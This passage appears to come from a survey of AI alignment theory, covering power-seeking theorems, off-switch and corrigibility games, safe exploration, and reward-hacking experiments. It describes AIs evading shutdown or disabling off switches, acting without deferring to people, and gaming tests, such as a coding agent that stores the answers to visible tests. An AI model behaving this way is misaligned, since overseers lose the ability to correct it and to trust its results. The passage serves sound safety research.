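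It also fails for agents that are too weak. Turner and Tadepalli's main example is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player explores a temple and collects items. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never learned to leave the first room, so no change to the reward could make it leave. A better algorithm that can explore three more rooms will find a sword as well as the key in the first room. If its reward makes it stay for the key, swapping the values of the key and sword makes it leave. The tendency to leave therefore appears once the algorithm can explore enough, well before it plays optimally. Turner and Tadepalli argue that agents at the time were safe to train in this respect only because they could not learn such complex behaviour.

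Starting with ideal agents succeeded here, since theorists found a tendency in the ideal case and then identified the weaker property that produced it. But the extension to real learning algorithms is partly conjecture. Turner and Tadepalli prove it for a simple learner that tries five actions a limited number of times. They also expect that, under mild conditions, procedures that approach a retargetable ideal as they run longer will show the tendency after some time T. T has no stated value, like the capability level C in a typical result in the limit.

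Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a theorem about agents that fall short of the optimum by at most ε. If an agent's total reward is always within ε of the best possible, its power in any state is within (1 − γ)ε/γ of an optimal agent's. With γ = 0.9, total reward can be as high as 10, and the two-option state still gives more power than shutdown as long as ε is below 1.5. This compares what the agent could achieve from each state, but does not determine which state it will choose. An agent with the same ε might accept shutdown whenever doing so lowers its total reward by less than 1.5.

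### What the critics think is missing

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the theorems fall well short of showing that AI is likely to disempower humanity. His *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates three claims: that power would help agents with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, but he thinks the theorems mostly concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown.

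His most inventive objection adds a place called Dreamland. An agent that enters can never leave, but it can move freely among many harmless states, such as ones where it counts sheep. Suppose Dreamland contains 97 of the 100 states where an agent could end up. In 97% of reshufflings, the best state is in Dreamland, so by the counting argument most agents should go there. If that is right, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. A defender might answer that a sophisticated agent would see that these states are much the same and value them alike. But then we can infer little about what agents will do from the number of states, and the argument about shutdown relied on that number too.

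Thorstad also doubts that reshuffled rewards describe goals an agent could easily have had. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, but this does not show that he narrowly avoided becoming one. Turner and colleagues had already conceded part of this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they added that it may still be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

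Thorstad described a "wise fool" problem in an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). The theorems model agents with simple reinforcement learning, yet the wider argument requires the same agents to be clever enough to defeat humanity. He considers it implausible that such agents would be so poor at recognising reasons not to do so. In the 2026 paper, he reports that GPT-4o refused on moral grounds when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer. The refusal is evidence that the model knows what people would object to, but weaker evidence about what an agent will do when its training has rewarded something else, as with the hypothetical coding agent that deleted a failing test.

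Another philosopher, J. Dmitri Gallow, tested instrumental convergence on an ideally rational agent in *Instrumental Divergence*. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are random. Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. When Sia has more options or faces a series of decisions, he finds three biases: towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its current desires, and towards choices that lead to more choices later.

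The last of these resembles Turner and colleagues' result, but Gallow shows that it is not a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. With up to ten rounds there are eleven plans, and ten of them begin with roulette. If Sia is equally likely to adopt each plan, it will probably start by risking its life. Gallow also argues that an agent may care about what it does as well as where it ends up. For example, a machine that wants to calculate digits of π might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to conquer anyone.

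Tarsney (2025) concludes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the claim about power contains "at least an element of truth" but may be of limited use for prediction.

These criticisms apply to ideal agents as much as to limited ones. The theorems still hold fairly well for agents that are not optimal, but even for an optimal agent they do not show which goals it is likely to have. To find that out, researchers need to know what real training processes produce, which they cannot learn by counting all possible reward functions. The best argument here for a separate theory of limited agents is that their goals come from a finite learning process, which idealised models leave out.

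### Solutions that are nearly complete

People's methods for aligning an AI have limits as well. adamShimi's warning about reading most, but not all, of what a model computes also applies to other arguments that reduce alignment to one subproblem. For instance, some researchers argue that it is enough to align one AI with one person, because that AI could then work out how many AIs should serve many people. This may be true of an AI that understands what its user would want after long reflection. It is much less plausible for an AI that merely does as it is told without killing anyone, and adamShimi expected people to have this less capable kind long before the other.

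A hypothetical case shows why the last few per cent of detection accuracy can matter. Suppose 100 of 1,000 trained models contain a harmful plan, and researchers can detect 99 of them. If they discard those 99, one harmful model remains. If they instead retrain each of the 99 until they no longer detect the plan, and in a fifth of cases the retraining hides the plan without removing it, about 21 harmful models pass inspection. Both policies would be safe with a perfect detector, so an analysis that assumed perfect detection would not reveal the difference.

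adamShimi did not conclude that partial interpretability is useless. He suggested combining it with a mathematical account of problems such as deception, so that researchers would know what to look for and would not have to read everything.

Defenders of strong assumptions can reply, as one commenter on Garrabrant's post did, that tests can show whether a component is capable enough. Such tests work for a component whose performance people can measure, such as a predictor of human choices in familiar situations, but they work less well for interpretability, because researchers do not know how much they have failed to interpret.

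The same commenter thought their own proposal needed only the mild assumption that one more step of training does not make a model much stronger than it was before. The reply was that this may not be enough when a model trains on both sides of an asymmetric game, such as one where one side proposes plans and the other finds their flaws, because the model might improve at one side faster than the other. So the assumption has to cover each skill separately, and tests of overall capability would not show that it holds.

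Defenders get some further support from Russell and Subramanian, who speculate that good designs will stay much the same across a fairly wide range of machine speeds. The exceptions are machines so small that a slight change in speed alters the best program, and machines so powerful that they can compute ideal decisions. If they are right, a design tested on one machine would often remain good on a somewhat faster one. The toy agent with three rules is clearly in the range where designs are not stable.

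### Guarantees with finite resources

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic programme tries to keep the rigour of idealised theory while dropping some of its assumptions. It builds on regret bounds, which limit how much reward an agent loses, compared with the best policy in hindsight, while it learns about its environment. The safety case for debate uses a bound of this kind for losses during online training. Researchers who know the constants in such a bound can calculate how many decisions it takes for the average loss to fall to a given level, which they can't do from a result that holds only in the limit.

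Ordinary bounds often assume that the true environment is one of the hypotheses the agent considers. A limited agent usually cannot meet this condition, because the world is more complex than any model it can hold. Even AIXI fails to meet it when the world contains a second AIXI. Kosoy's programme therefore allows hypotheses that describe the world only partly. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, which Kosoy lists among the programme's recent results, uses models that assign each decision a set of probability distributions instead of a single one.

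Suppose, for example, that an agent knows only that the chance of rain is between 30% and 60%. Carrying an umbrella means a loss of 1, and getting wet means a loss of 3. An agent that settled on 30% would leave the umbrella at home, for an expected loss of 0.9. An agent that guards against the whole range would take the umbrella, because the expected loss without it could be as high as 1.8. It does slightly worse when the chance of rain is low, but it gets a guarantee that doesn't depend on having the right model.

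The larger aim is Physicalist Superimitation, an alignment protocol that Kosoy designed to learn a user's values reliably and act on them. It remains a hypothesis. A later comment on *The Learning Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023*, an overview of the programme, reports new publications but also more open problems ready for work than researchers to work on them.

Even a finite regret bound compares an agent's losses only with what it could still have earned. If an early mistake is irreversible, the best policy from that point on may also be very bad, and a learner can match it without having avoided the harm. Kosoy proposes to address this by starting the agent with some actions it already knows to be safe. The guarantee then depends on whether those actions are safe while the agent is still learning.

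## Do proofs about shutdown and exploration survive imperfection?

An agent that starts with some actions it knows to be safe still has to decide when to try something new and when to let people stop it. Theorists have proved results about both decisions for ideal agents. The shutdown result is that an AI unsure of what people want gains by letting them switch it off. The exploration result concerns learners that eventually act optimally in any environment. Relaxing the assumptions of these proofs one at a time shows whether each conclusion weakens slightly or reverses.

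### Why an uncertain AI gains by waiting

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for an agent without the usual incentive to avoid shutdown. In their game, a robot wants whatever is best for a human and is considering an action whose value to the human is U. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to permit it or switch the robot off. This is an assistance game, meaning that the AI shares a person's payoff but has to learn what it is. An older name for such games is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL).

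A rational human permits the action only if U is at least 0, so waiting yields max(U, 0). Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. Averaging over the robot's beliefs gives

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The right-hand side is the most the robot can expect without asking. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or harm.

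Suppose U is +10 or −8 with equal odds. Acting at once is worth 1 on average, while waiting for the human's decision is worth 5, because the human permits the good action and stops the bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never lowers a rational agent's expected payoff. But the robot has to treat the human's choice as information about U. It would have no reason to stay exposed to lightning that was as likely to switch it off when the action was good as when it was bad.

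### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability q. Half the time the action is good and goes ahead with probability 1 − q, which contributes 5(1 − q). Half the time it is bad and goes ahead with probability q, which contributes −4q. Waiting is worth 5 − 9q in total, so the robot waits unless q exceeds 4/9.

A more confident robot tolerates much less error. If it assigns probability p to +10, with p above 4/9, it stops waiting when the error rate q exceeds 8(1 − p)/(8 + 2p).

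| Robot's confidence in +10 | Value of acting | Value of waiting if the human never errs | Error rate at which it stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 44% |
| 90% | 8.2 | 9 | 8.2% |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.8% |
| 99.9% | 9.982 | 9.99 | 0.08% |

If the robot is certain, it has no reason to wait for anyone who might err. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a robot is sometimes right not to wait. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

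An overconfident robot may act when it should wait for the human. Suppose it is 90% sure that acting will yield +10 rather than −8, but the odds are really even, and the human errs 10% of the time. The robot calculates an expected value of 8.2 for acting and 8.02 for waiting, so it acts. The true expected values are 1 for acting and 4.1 for waiting, so acting loses 3.1 on average, although the robot expected it to gain 0.18.

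Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also study a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

π(U) is the probability that the human permits an action of value U, and π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises with U. C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is larger when the robot is more uncertain and the human's choices track U more closely. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the overruling were random. Designers could make the robot wait more often by making it more uncertain, but this would make it less useful. In the simulations, the human did best when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence it had. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017)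 extends the model to other patterns of belief and human error.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2025) gives an example in which a small chance of human error is enough to make an AI act without asking. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering whether to book a hotel for Alice. It thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5 if her answer is reliable. But people sometimes misrepresent their preferences, even to themselves. If there is a chance ε that Alice's answer does so, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, and Rob stops asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%.

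The theorem about free information still holds in this example, but an AI can have good reason to listen to people without having any reason to obey them. When Rob defers, it learns Alice's answer but gives up the option of booking anyway if she says no. At ε = 2%, deferring is worth 39.68, while listening and then choosing is worth 40, because Rob would book whatever Alice said.

One reply is that Rob is right to book if its beliefs are reasonable. Neth accepts this but points out that the off-switch game was supposed to mean designers didn't have to specify human preferences exactly. If deference depends on the AI's prior beliefs about those preferences, designers have to get the prior right instead, which may be just as hard. This objection is stronger than the one based on the 1.2% figure, because at that threshold Rob loses almost nothing by not asking, provided its beliefs are accurate.

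Neth's other argument is about the AI's reasoning. The theorem about free information assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a limited agent will only approximate it. If an agent gives any probability to updating wrongly, there is some situation in which it should refuse free information. This breaks the guarantee, but the argument doesn't establish how often such situations arise.

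Two more assumptions matter even if the human never errs. The first is that asking does not reduce the robot's payoff. With a perfect human, the 90% confident robot gains only 0.8 by waiting, so it will not ask if asking reduces its payoff by more than that. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies when to use limited human oversight, in a model that does not depend on the AI being unsure of people's preferences. The second assumption is that the human is the robot's only source of information about U. Otherwise, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, the robot might disable the switch, learn about U in some other way, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on both how well calibrated the AI is and where it can get its information.

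### A sign error

The off-switch game assumes that the robot, though uncertain about U, correctly describes what it is uncertain about. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) drops that assumption. In Carey's game, a risky path is worth 2 − 52θ to the human and a safe path is worth 1. The human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal odds, so the risky path is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programming error flips a sign and the AI believes the risky path is worth 2 + 52θ. It then takes the risky path whatever the human recommends, because it expects that path to be worth either 2 or 54, both more than the safe path.

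The error and θ = 1 coincide 5% of the time. Each time, the human loses 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the human cannot come out ahead with any strategy. Adding an off switch that the AI may choose to obey doesn't help, because the faulty AI has no reason to obey it. The failure doesn't come from a lack of information, since the more certain the AI is that θ = 1, the better it expects the disastrous path to be.

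Carey then hard-codes the AI to shut down on command. The human can now recommend the safe path and order a shutdown if the AI takes the risky one, for an average of 0.9. But if the AI can avoid the part of the game where the switch operates, the faulty AI does so, and the average is negative again. Giving the AI a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly. Another remedy, utility indifference, gives it exactly the reward it would have expected from continuing. This works in a version of the game where going around the switch slightly lowers the AI's reward, but fails in one where the AI can reuse the switch's hardware for a small gain.

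Carey also considers a safeguard that checks whether the AI's model predicts the human's choices. Suppose the human keeps choosing a good action over a bad one, but the AI's model treats them as the same action. The AI predicts every choice correctly, passes the test, and then performs the bad action indefinitely. Carey concludes that the off switch should depend on a small module whose code people can verify, and that the rest of the system should have no incentive to remove it. Designers would still have to solve the incentive problem, but they would have far less to get right overall.

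### When the AI knows something the human doesn't

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) keeps the human rational and the AI's objective correct, but gives both the human and the AI private information. In its main example, an AI writes code to delete a user's files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code is the legacy or modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

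| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the user can judge only by the version, so the user's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the average rises to 1.75. So an AI that is trying to help, and is right about what helping means, should sometimes act without asking the human, even when the human is rational.

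This reverses the theorem's conclusion about deference, though the user gains from the AI's behaviour. The difficulty disappears if the AI can tell the user which type of code it wrote, because the user can then make the right choice in all four cases, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the AI can communicate everything it has observed, it can always defer without lowering the best achievable payoff.

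Partial improvements in information have less predictable effects. In a variant with operating system versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the AI always waits if the user can see only the first digit. If the user can see the full version number, the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but under the best policy the AI waits for only one of its two types of code. Allowing the AI to send short messages can also make it wait less often. More information never lowers the payoff when both sides play optimally, but it may give people fewer chances to intervene. Garber and colleagues still see reason for concern because the payoff in the model may not capture everything the person cares about. They leave open how often real situations resemble their examples.

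### Ranking deference above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) bases deference on how the agent's utilities are weighted, rather than on uncertainty. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five utilities: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The task utility cannot exceed a bound B, and the weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh a failure to wait. Nayebi proves that the optimal agent always waits in a one-round game, whatever each side knows and even if the human sometimes errs.

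A sign error in the task utility would therefore not stop this agent from waiting, which is an advance on the off-switch game. Designers still have to get the utility for waiting right, because a sign error there would stop it. Waiting every time also loses an average of 0.75 in the file-deletion example, unless the AI tells the user which code it has written.

For one round, Nayebi bounds the probability that an imperfect agent acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible. The probability is at most Cε, where ε combines the error in the learned utilities with the agent's failure to plan optimally, and C depends on how far apart the weights are. If the three safety margins between the weights are all at least 1, C is at most 3, so an ε of 0.01 means at most a 3% chance of failure.

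The guarantee for many rounds is much weaker. If γ is again the discount rate, each safety margin has to exceed

e = 2B_max · γ/(1 − γ),

where B_max is the sum of the four safety weights plus B times the task weight. The margins can all exceed e only if the weight on waiting is above 2e and the other three safety weights are each above e. B_max is then more than 5e, which is possible only if γ is below 1/11. Reinforcement learning commonly uses values near 0.99. An agent that met the condition would care about the next round less than a tenth as much as about the present one.

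The bound on failure over T rounds also contains the sum 1 + γ^(−1) + … + γ^(−(T−1)). With γ below 1/11, this exceeds 2.5 billion after ten rounds. An agent that hardly values later rounds can behave badly in them and still be close to optimal overall, so we can infer little from near-optimality about its behaviour in those rounds. The guarantee that people benefit over many rounds is weaker still, because it applies only if the task utility is always at its maximum, B, and even then holds only with zero error. A real agent might do much better than the proof guarantees.

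Nayebi also proves that no procedure can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate these safety conditions. But checking for violations over a fixed and reasonably small number of steps is feasible. Nayebi does not present the design as ready for current language models, because developers would first need ways to learn the separate utilities.

### Learners that have to try everything

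An off switch is useful only if someone can press it before the damage is done, and a learning agent may cause irreversible damage just by trying an action to find out what it does. Most theory of reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, avoids this problem by assuming that every state of the world can be reached from every other, so an agent can recover from any mistake.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied what happens without it. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate, the expected future reward from its policy approaches the best available from its current position. This is a weak standard, because an agent stuck in a trap can still meet it.

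Even so, meeting this standard is enough to leave the agent destroyed or incapacitated, provided the real environment offers no way to get almost maximal reward forever. Under that assumption, the theorem shows that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to an asymptotically optimal agent. An event becomes inaccessible if, from some time on, the agent has no recognisable opportunity to bring it about with more than a negligible probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it cannot destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation and compare it to a psychiatric hospital that keeps pens away from patients.

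The proof relies on a hypothesis that the agent can never rule out. Suppose the agent has tried some dangerous sequence of actions nine times, without benefit. Some computable environment has behaved exactly like the real one so far but will give maximal reward forever after a tenth try. An agent that must become optimal in every computable environment cannot ignore this one indefinitely, so it has to try again. The same argument applies after each further try, so the agent tries the sequence infinitely often as long as the opportunity keeps arising.

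If each try destroys the agent with probability at least δ, it survives n tries with probability at most (1 − δ)^n. With δ = 1%, this bound is about 37% for 100 tries and about 0.004% for 1,000. For any fixed δ above zero, the bound tends to zero as n grows.

The theorem puts no limit on how long destruction might take, and it could be astronomically long because the tries can become rarer and rarer. The agent also has to take every computable environment seriously, including absurd ones, and nobody has built such an agent. Still, the theorem is a good example of what analysis in the limit can reveal. Cohen and colleagues argue that ordinary safety problems, such as crashes by self-driving cars, may fade as AI improves, whereas this problem comes from the standard of success itself.

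A similar difficulty arises without infinite time in the much simpler "Heaven or Hell" problem, which Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. An agent chooses between two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. No learning method can guarantee a good result, however much computing power it has, because the agent learns which action was right only after making an irreversible choice.

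An agent can also stop exploring. AIXI, Hutter's ideal learner, is not asymptotically optimal and may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler agent that chooses between a sure reward of 0.5 and an action that gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, though that time may never come. At the start, trying the unknown action has an expected value of about 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103, and the expected value of another try is at most about 0.46. The agent then takes the sure reward forever, so it can't discover a later improvement. How careful the agent is depends on its prior beliefs.

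### Asking for help, or doing nothing

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee is more likely to let the mentor choose the next actions when it expects to learn a lot from watching. It has only a finite amount to learn, so the probability that it defers tends to zero. Its expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

In one experiment, a simplified Mentee moved around a 10-by-10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that took away 30 points per step forever. Its mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee deferred to its mentor on about 7% of steps. It earned more on average than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. The mentor's knowledge of every trap gave Mentee an advantage. The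 theorem doesn't guarantee Mentee's safety either, because Mentee may still destroy itself while acting on its own if it generalises badly from what it has seen.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, any learning method that can ask a mentor for help either keeps asking at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But when the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were recoverable, the agent can learn it safely while asking less and less often.

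The 2025 paper that describes the Heaven or Hell problem extends this to agents that must also earn reward. It assumes that lessons from one situation carry over to similar ones. The agent asks for help in unfamiliar situations, and its regret (its total loss compared with a mentor who started in the same position) grows more slowly than the number of steps T. This standard is demanding when mistakes are permanent, because an early catastrophe can add regret proportional to T. The chance of such a catastrophe therefore has to shrink towards zero as T grows.

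The guarantee also gives a rate, unlike asymptotic optimality. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on regret grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so the bound on average loss per step falls like T^(−1/(2n+2)). Reducing that average bound tenfold takes a million times as many steps when n = 2 and 10^22 times as many when n = 10. An agent could do better than the worst case, but in a complicated environment the bound would guarantee little over any realistic period.

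*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) considers an agent that has no mentor and can either follow a given policy or do nothing, which is always safe and worth 0. The agent does nothing when a situation looks too unfamiliar. If situations are drawn from a fixed distribution, its average loss tends to zero. But it has no safe way to learn where acting would help if every situation is very different from anything it has seen. The result also assumes that doing nothing is safe, which would not be true for a self-driving car on a motorway.

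### Gradual losses and reversals

In the off-switch game, human error does gradual damage as long as the robot's beliefs are right. If U is equally likely to be +10 or −8, and the human decides wrongly with probability q, the robot's expected payoff is the larger of 5 − 9q from waiting for the human and 1 from acting without waiting. This falls smoothly as q rises, and the robot stops waiting exactly when waiting stops helping. But if the robot is wrongly 90% sure that U is +10, it stops waiting once q passes 8.2%, and its real expected payoff drops from about 4.3 to 1. The robot doesn't expect this drop, because at that point it thinks the two options are about equally good.

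Private information also does little harm when the AI has the right objective and can tell people what it knows. Small errors in Nayebi's one-round design raise the bound on failure only proportionally. Carey's sign error reverses the result because the truth is not among the possibilities the AI considers, so learning more doesn't correct it. Treating an irreversible environment as recoverable has the same effect on exploration, because a learner that assumes it can undo any mistake has no reason to avoid one it can't. Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a method that assumes the noise in its data follows a bell curve, which often fails only slightly when the noise has a different shape.

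Greater capability helps with some of these imperfections and can worsen others. An AI that gathers more evidence usually becomes more confident, and if its model is sound, it will need people's corrections less often. But if its model is wrong, it may become confident enough to ignore corrections while it still needs them. At 99.9% confidence in the +10 action, it would overrule anyone it expected to be wrong more than once in about 1,250 decisions. As with debate, theorists made progress by modelling the human's and the agent's limits, but the repaired guarantees still depend on a trustworthy mentor, a correct utility for waiting or a safe way to do nothing.

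## Does reward hacking shrink or grow as agents become more capable?

A sign error is an extreme flaw in an objective. More often, the objective is a proxy that leaves out something people care about because it is hard to measure. A video site can count clicks, but it can't easily measure whether its users are better off. Theory about ideal agents predicts that optimising an incomplete proxy eventually does harm, which suggests that stronger optimisers will do more harm. In experiments on language models, hacking rates rise with capability in some settings and fall in others.

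### What the theory predicts

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe a world with several attributes, each of which increases a person's utility. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. A robot receives a proxy utility function based on only some of the attributes, and it changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

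In their example, the designers of a content recommendation system value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 2 each and the other two at about 6.8, for a utility of 17.6. As the system moves resources towards revenue and engagement, utility first rises to 20, when all four equal 5, then falls to 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero. The proxy rises the whole time, from 4 to 14.1.

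The main theorem gives conditions under which optimising any fixed incomplete proxy eventually lowers the person's utility to or below any given level, however low. Roughly, states of the world that are far enough in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and some attribute outside the proxy must be able to fall far enough.

Another theorem shows that small initial increases in the proxy also increase true utility if the proxy contains the attributes that currently matter most to the person per unit of resources, and the robot wastes nothing. Weak optimisation therefore helps, but strong optimisation can do great damage, much as in the Goldilocks' Law of Marklund and colleagues. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that people keep revising the proxy, which works if the robot changes the world slowly enough for them to react.

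The theorem assumes a proxy whose score can always rise with more of what it counts. Many proxies for language models have a maximum score instead. For example, a program can't pass more than 100% of its tests, and a correct program passes as many as a fake one. An agent that can write the correct program loses no score by being honest, so the theorem doesn't determine what a very capable agent will do.

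### Sudden shifts in small networks

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, provided early experimental support for the theory. They trained agents on nine flawed proxies in simulations of road traffic, an epidemic and blood glucose, and in the video game *Riverraid*. They mainly varied the size of the agent's neural network, by factors of 100 to 10,000. More capable agents earned less true reward on five of the nine proxies, and on four of those the drop was sudden.

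In one traffic simulation, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded a high average speed. Agents with small neural networks let cars merge onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the merging cars altogether. This raised the average speed, because the cars already on the highway were more numerous and kept moving fast, but the average commute got longer because the merging cars were stuck. Extrapolating from the smaller networks would not have predicted this change.

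Greater capability did not always lower the true reward. In *Riverraid*, the proxy rewarded an agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, so they also scored more points. These agents learned a single task from scratch and did not know what drivers or players wanted. The same pattern may not hold for language models, which learn a great deal about what people want before anyone trains them on a proxy.

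### Visible and hidden tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 30 tasks, ranging from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests combined the same features in ways the specification required, so a correct program would pass both sets. The "reward hacking gap" is the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

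Every model came close to full marks on the visible tests. Models with lower scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, did worse on the hidden tests, so they had larger gaps between their visible and hidden scores. The gap also grew with program length. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in length, although length was a weak predictor (R² = 0.21).

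This looks like evidence that hacking shrinks with capability. However, the gap also counts honest failures, as four of the programs show.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap (points) | Reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler chosen by the search | 97% | 0% | 97 | It looks up stored answers to the visible tests |
| Earlier compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 | It is real but incomplete |
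| SQL database | 100% | 35% | 65 | Its features work separately but not together |
| C compiler built under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 | It accepts invalid programs |

The first compiler is a clear case of cheating. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The search procedure around the agent then selected this program over the real compiler because it passed more visible tests, so the model was not solely responsible for the outcome.

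The database has a gap two-thirds as large, yet Zhao and colleagues write that the agent was not deliberately hacking. It made each feature pass its own test but never designed the shared structure the features needed to work together. They found that deliberate exploits were rare overall and that weaker models produced more failures like the database. The finding about weaker models is therefore mostly about competence and is poor evidence that they cheat more, though it is a good reason to distrust their test results.

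The gap is also misleading for the weakest agents. A compiler that doesn't work at all fails both sets of tests, so its gap is zero. If agents improve from failing everything to passing everything, the gap can rise and then fall without any of them cheating.

Showing the agent better tests does not always reduce reward hacking. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap for the SQL database fell from 35 to 9 points, but the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points. They conclude that richer tests help an agent that can do the work, but can widen the gap when the work is too hard for it.

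More optimisation did not reliably help either. In earlier experiments in the same paper, agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips. The proxy was the speed of the program on its own, and the real goal was faster training of a whole AI model. The share of tasks with a proxy gain but no real gain rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Only the amount of optimisation changed, not the agents' models, so this is a closer test of the proxy theorem than a comparison between models. But it still doesn't distinguish cheating from honest improvements that fail to carry over to training.

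### Three effects of model size

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained four sizes of one model on questions about images, some of which it should answer and others it should refuse. Their simplest reward depended only on the form of the output and strongly favoured refusal, so a model could score well by refusing harmless questions. The share of outputs that a larger AI model classed as hacking fell from 42.6% at 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to 33.2% at 4 billion, 19.1% at 8 billion and 18.3% at 32 billion.

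Hacking nearly stopped falling beyond 8 billion parameters, and increasing model size didn't make the reward safe. Even at 32 billion parameters, the judge rated 54.9% of outputs as worse than the model's outputs before reinforcement learning. Changing the reward helped more reliably. When the reward also checked for keywords from a reference answer, hacking at 32 billion parameters fell to 11.9% and average quality improved.

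The effect of model size also depended on the training algorithm. Yao and colleagues tried an extreme setup that rewarded only one exact refusal phrase. With an algorithm called DAPO, the hacking rate fell from 67.2% to 45.5% as model size increased from 2 to 8 billion parameters. With another, RLOO, it stayed at 67–68%.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to satisfy simulated users. Half the users rewarded harmful answers they liked in the short term. One, an aspiring fashion model, wanted encouragement to start smoking to stay thin. The other half gave feedback closer to their real interests. The experimenters measured how much more harmful each model became towards the users it could exploit.

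Larger models did this less in a therapy setting, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm (−1 is a perfectly inverse ranking). The correlation was +0.81 in a setting where users asked for general advice and +0.72 in one about politics. Further experiments traced the reversal to features of the settings, including the role the prompt gave the model and how it could recognise exploitable users. The therapy prompt described such users as insecure and easily persuaded, whereas in the other two settings the model had to infer this from how they wrote, which more capable models do better.

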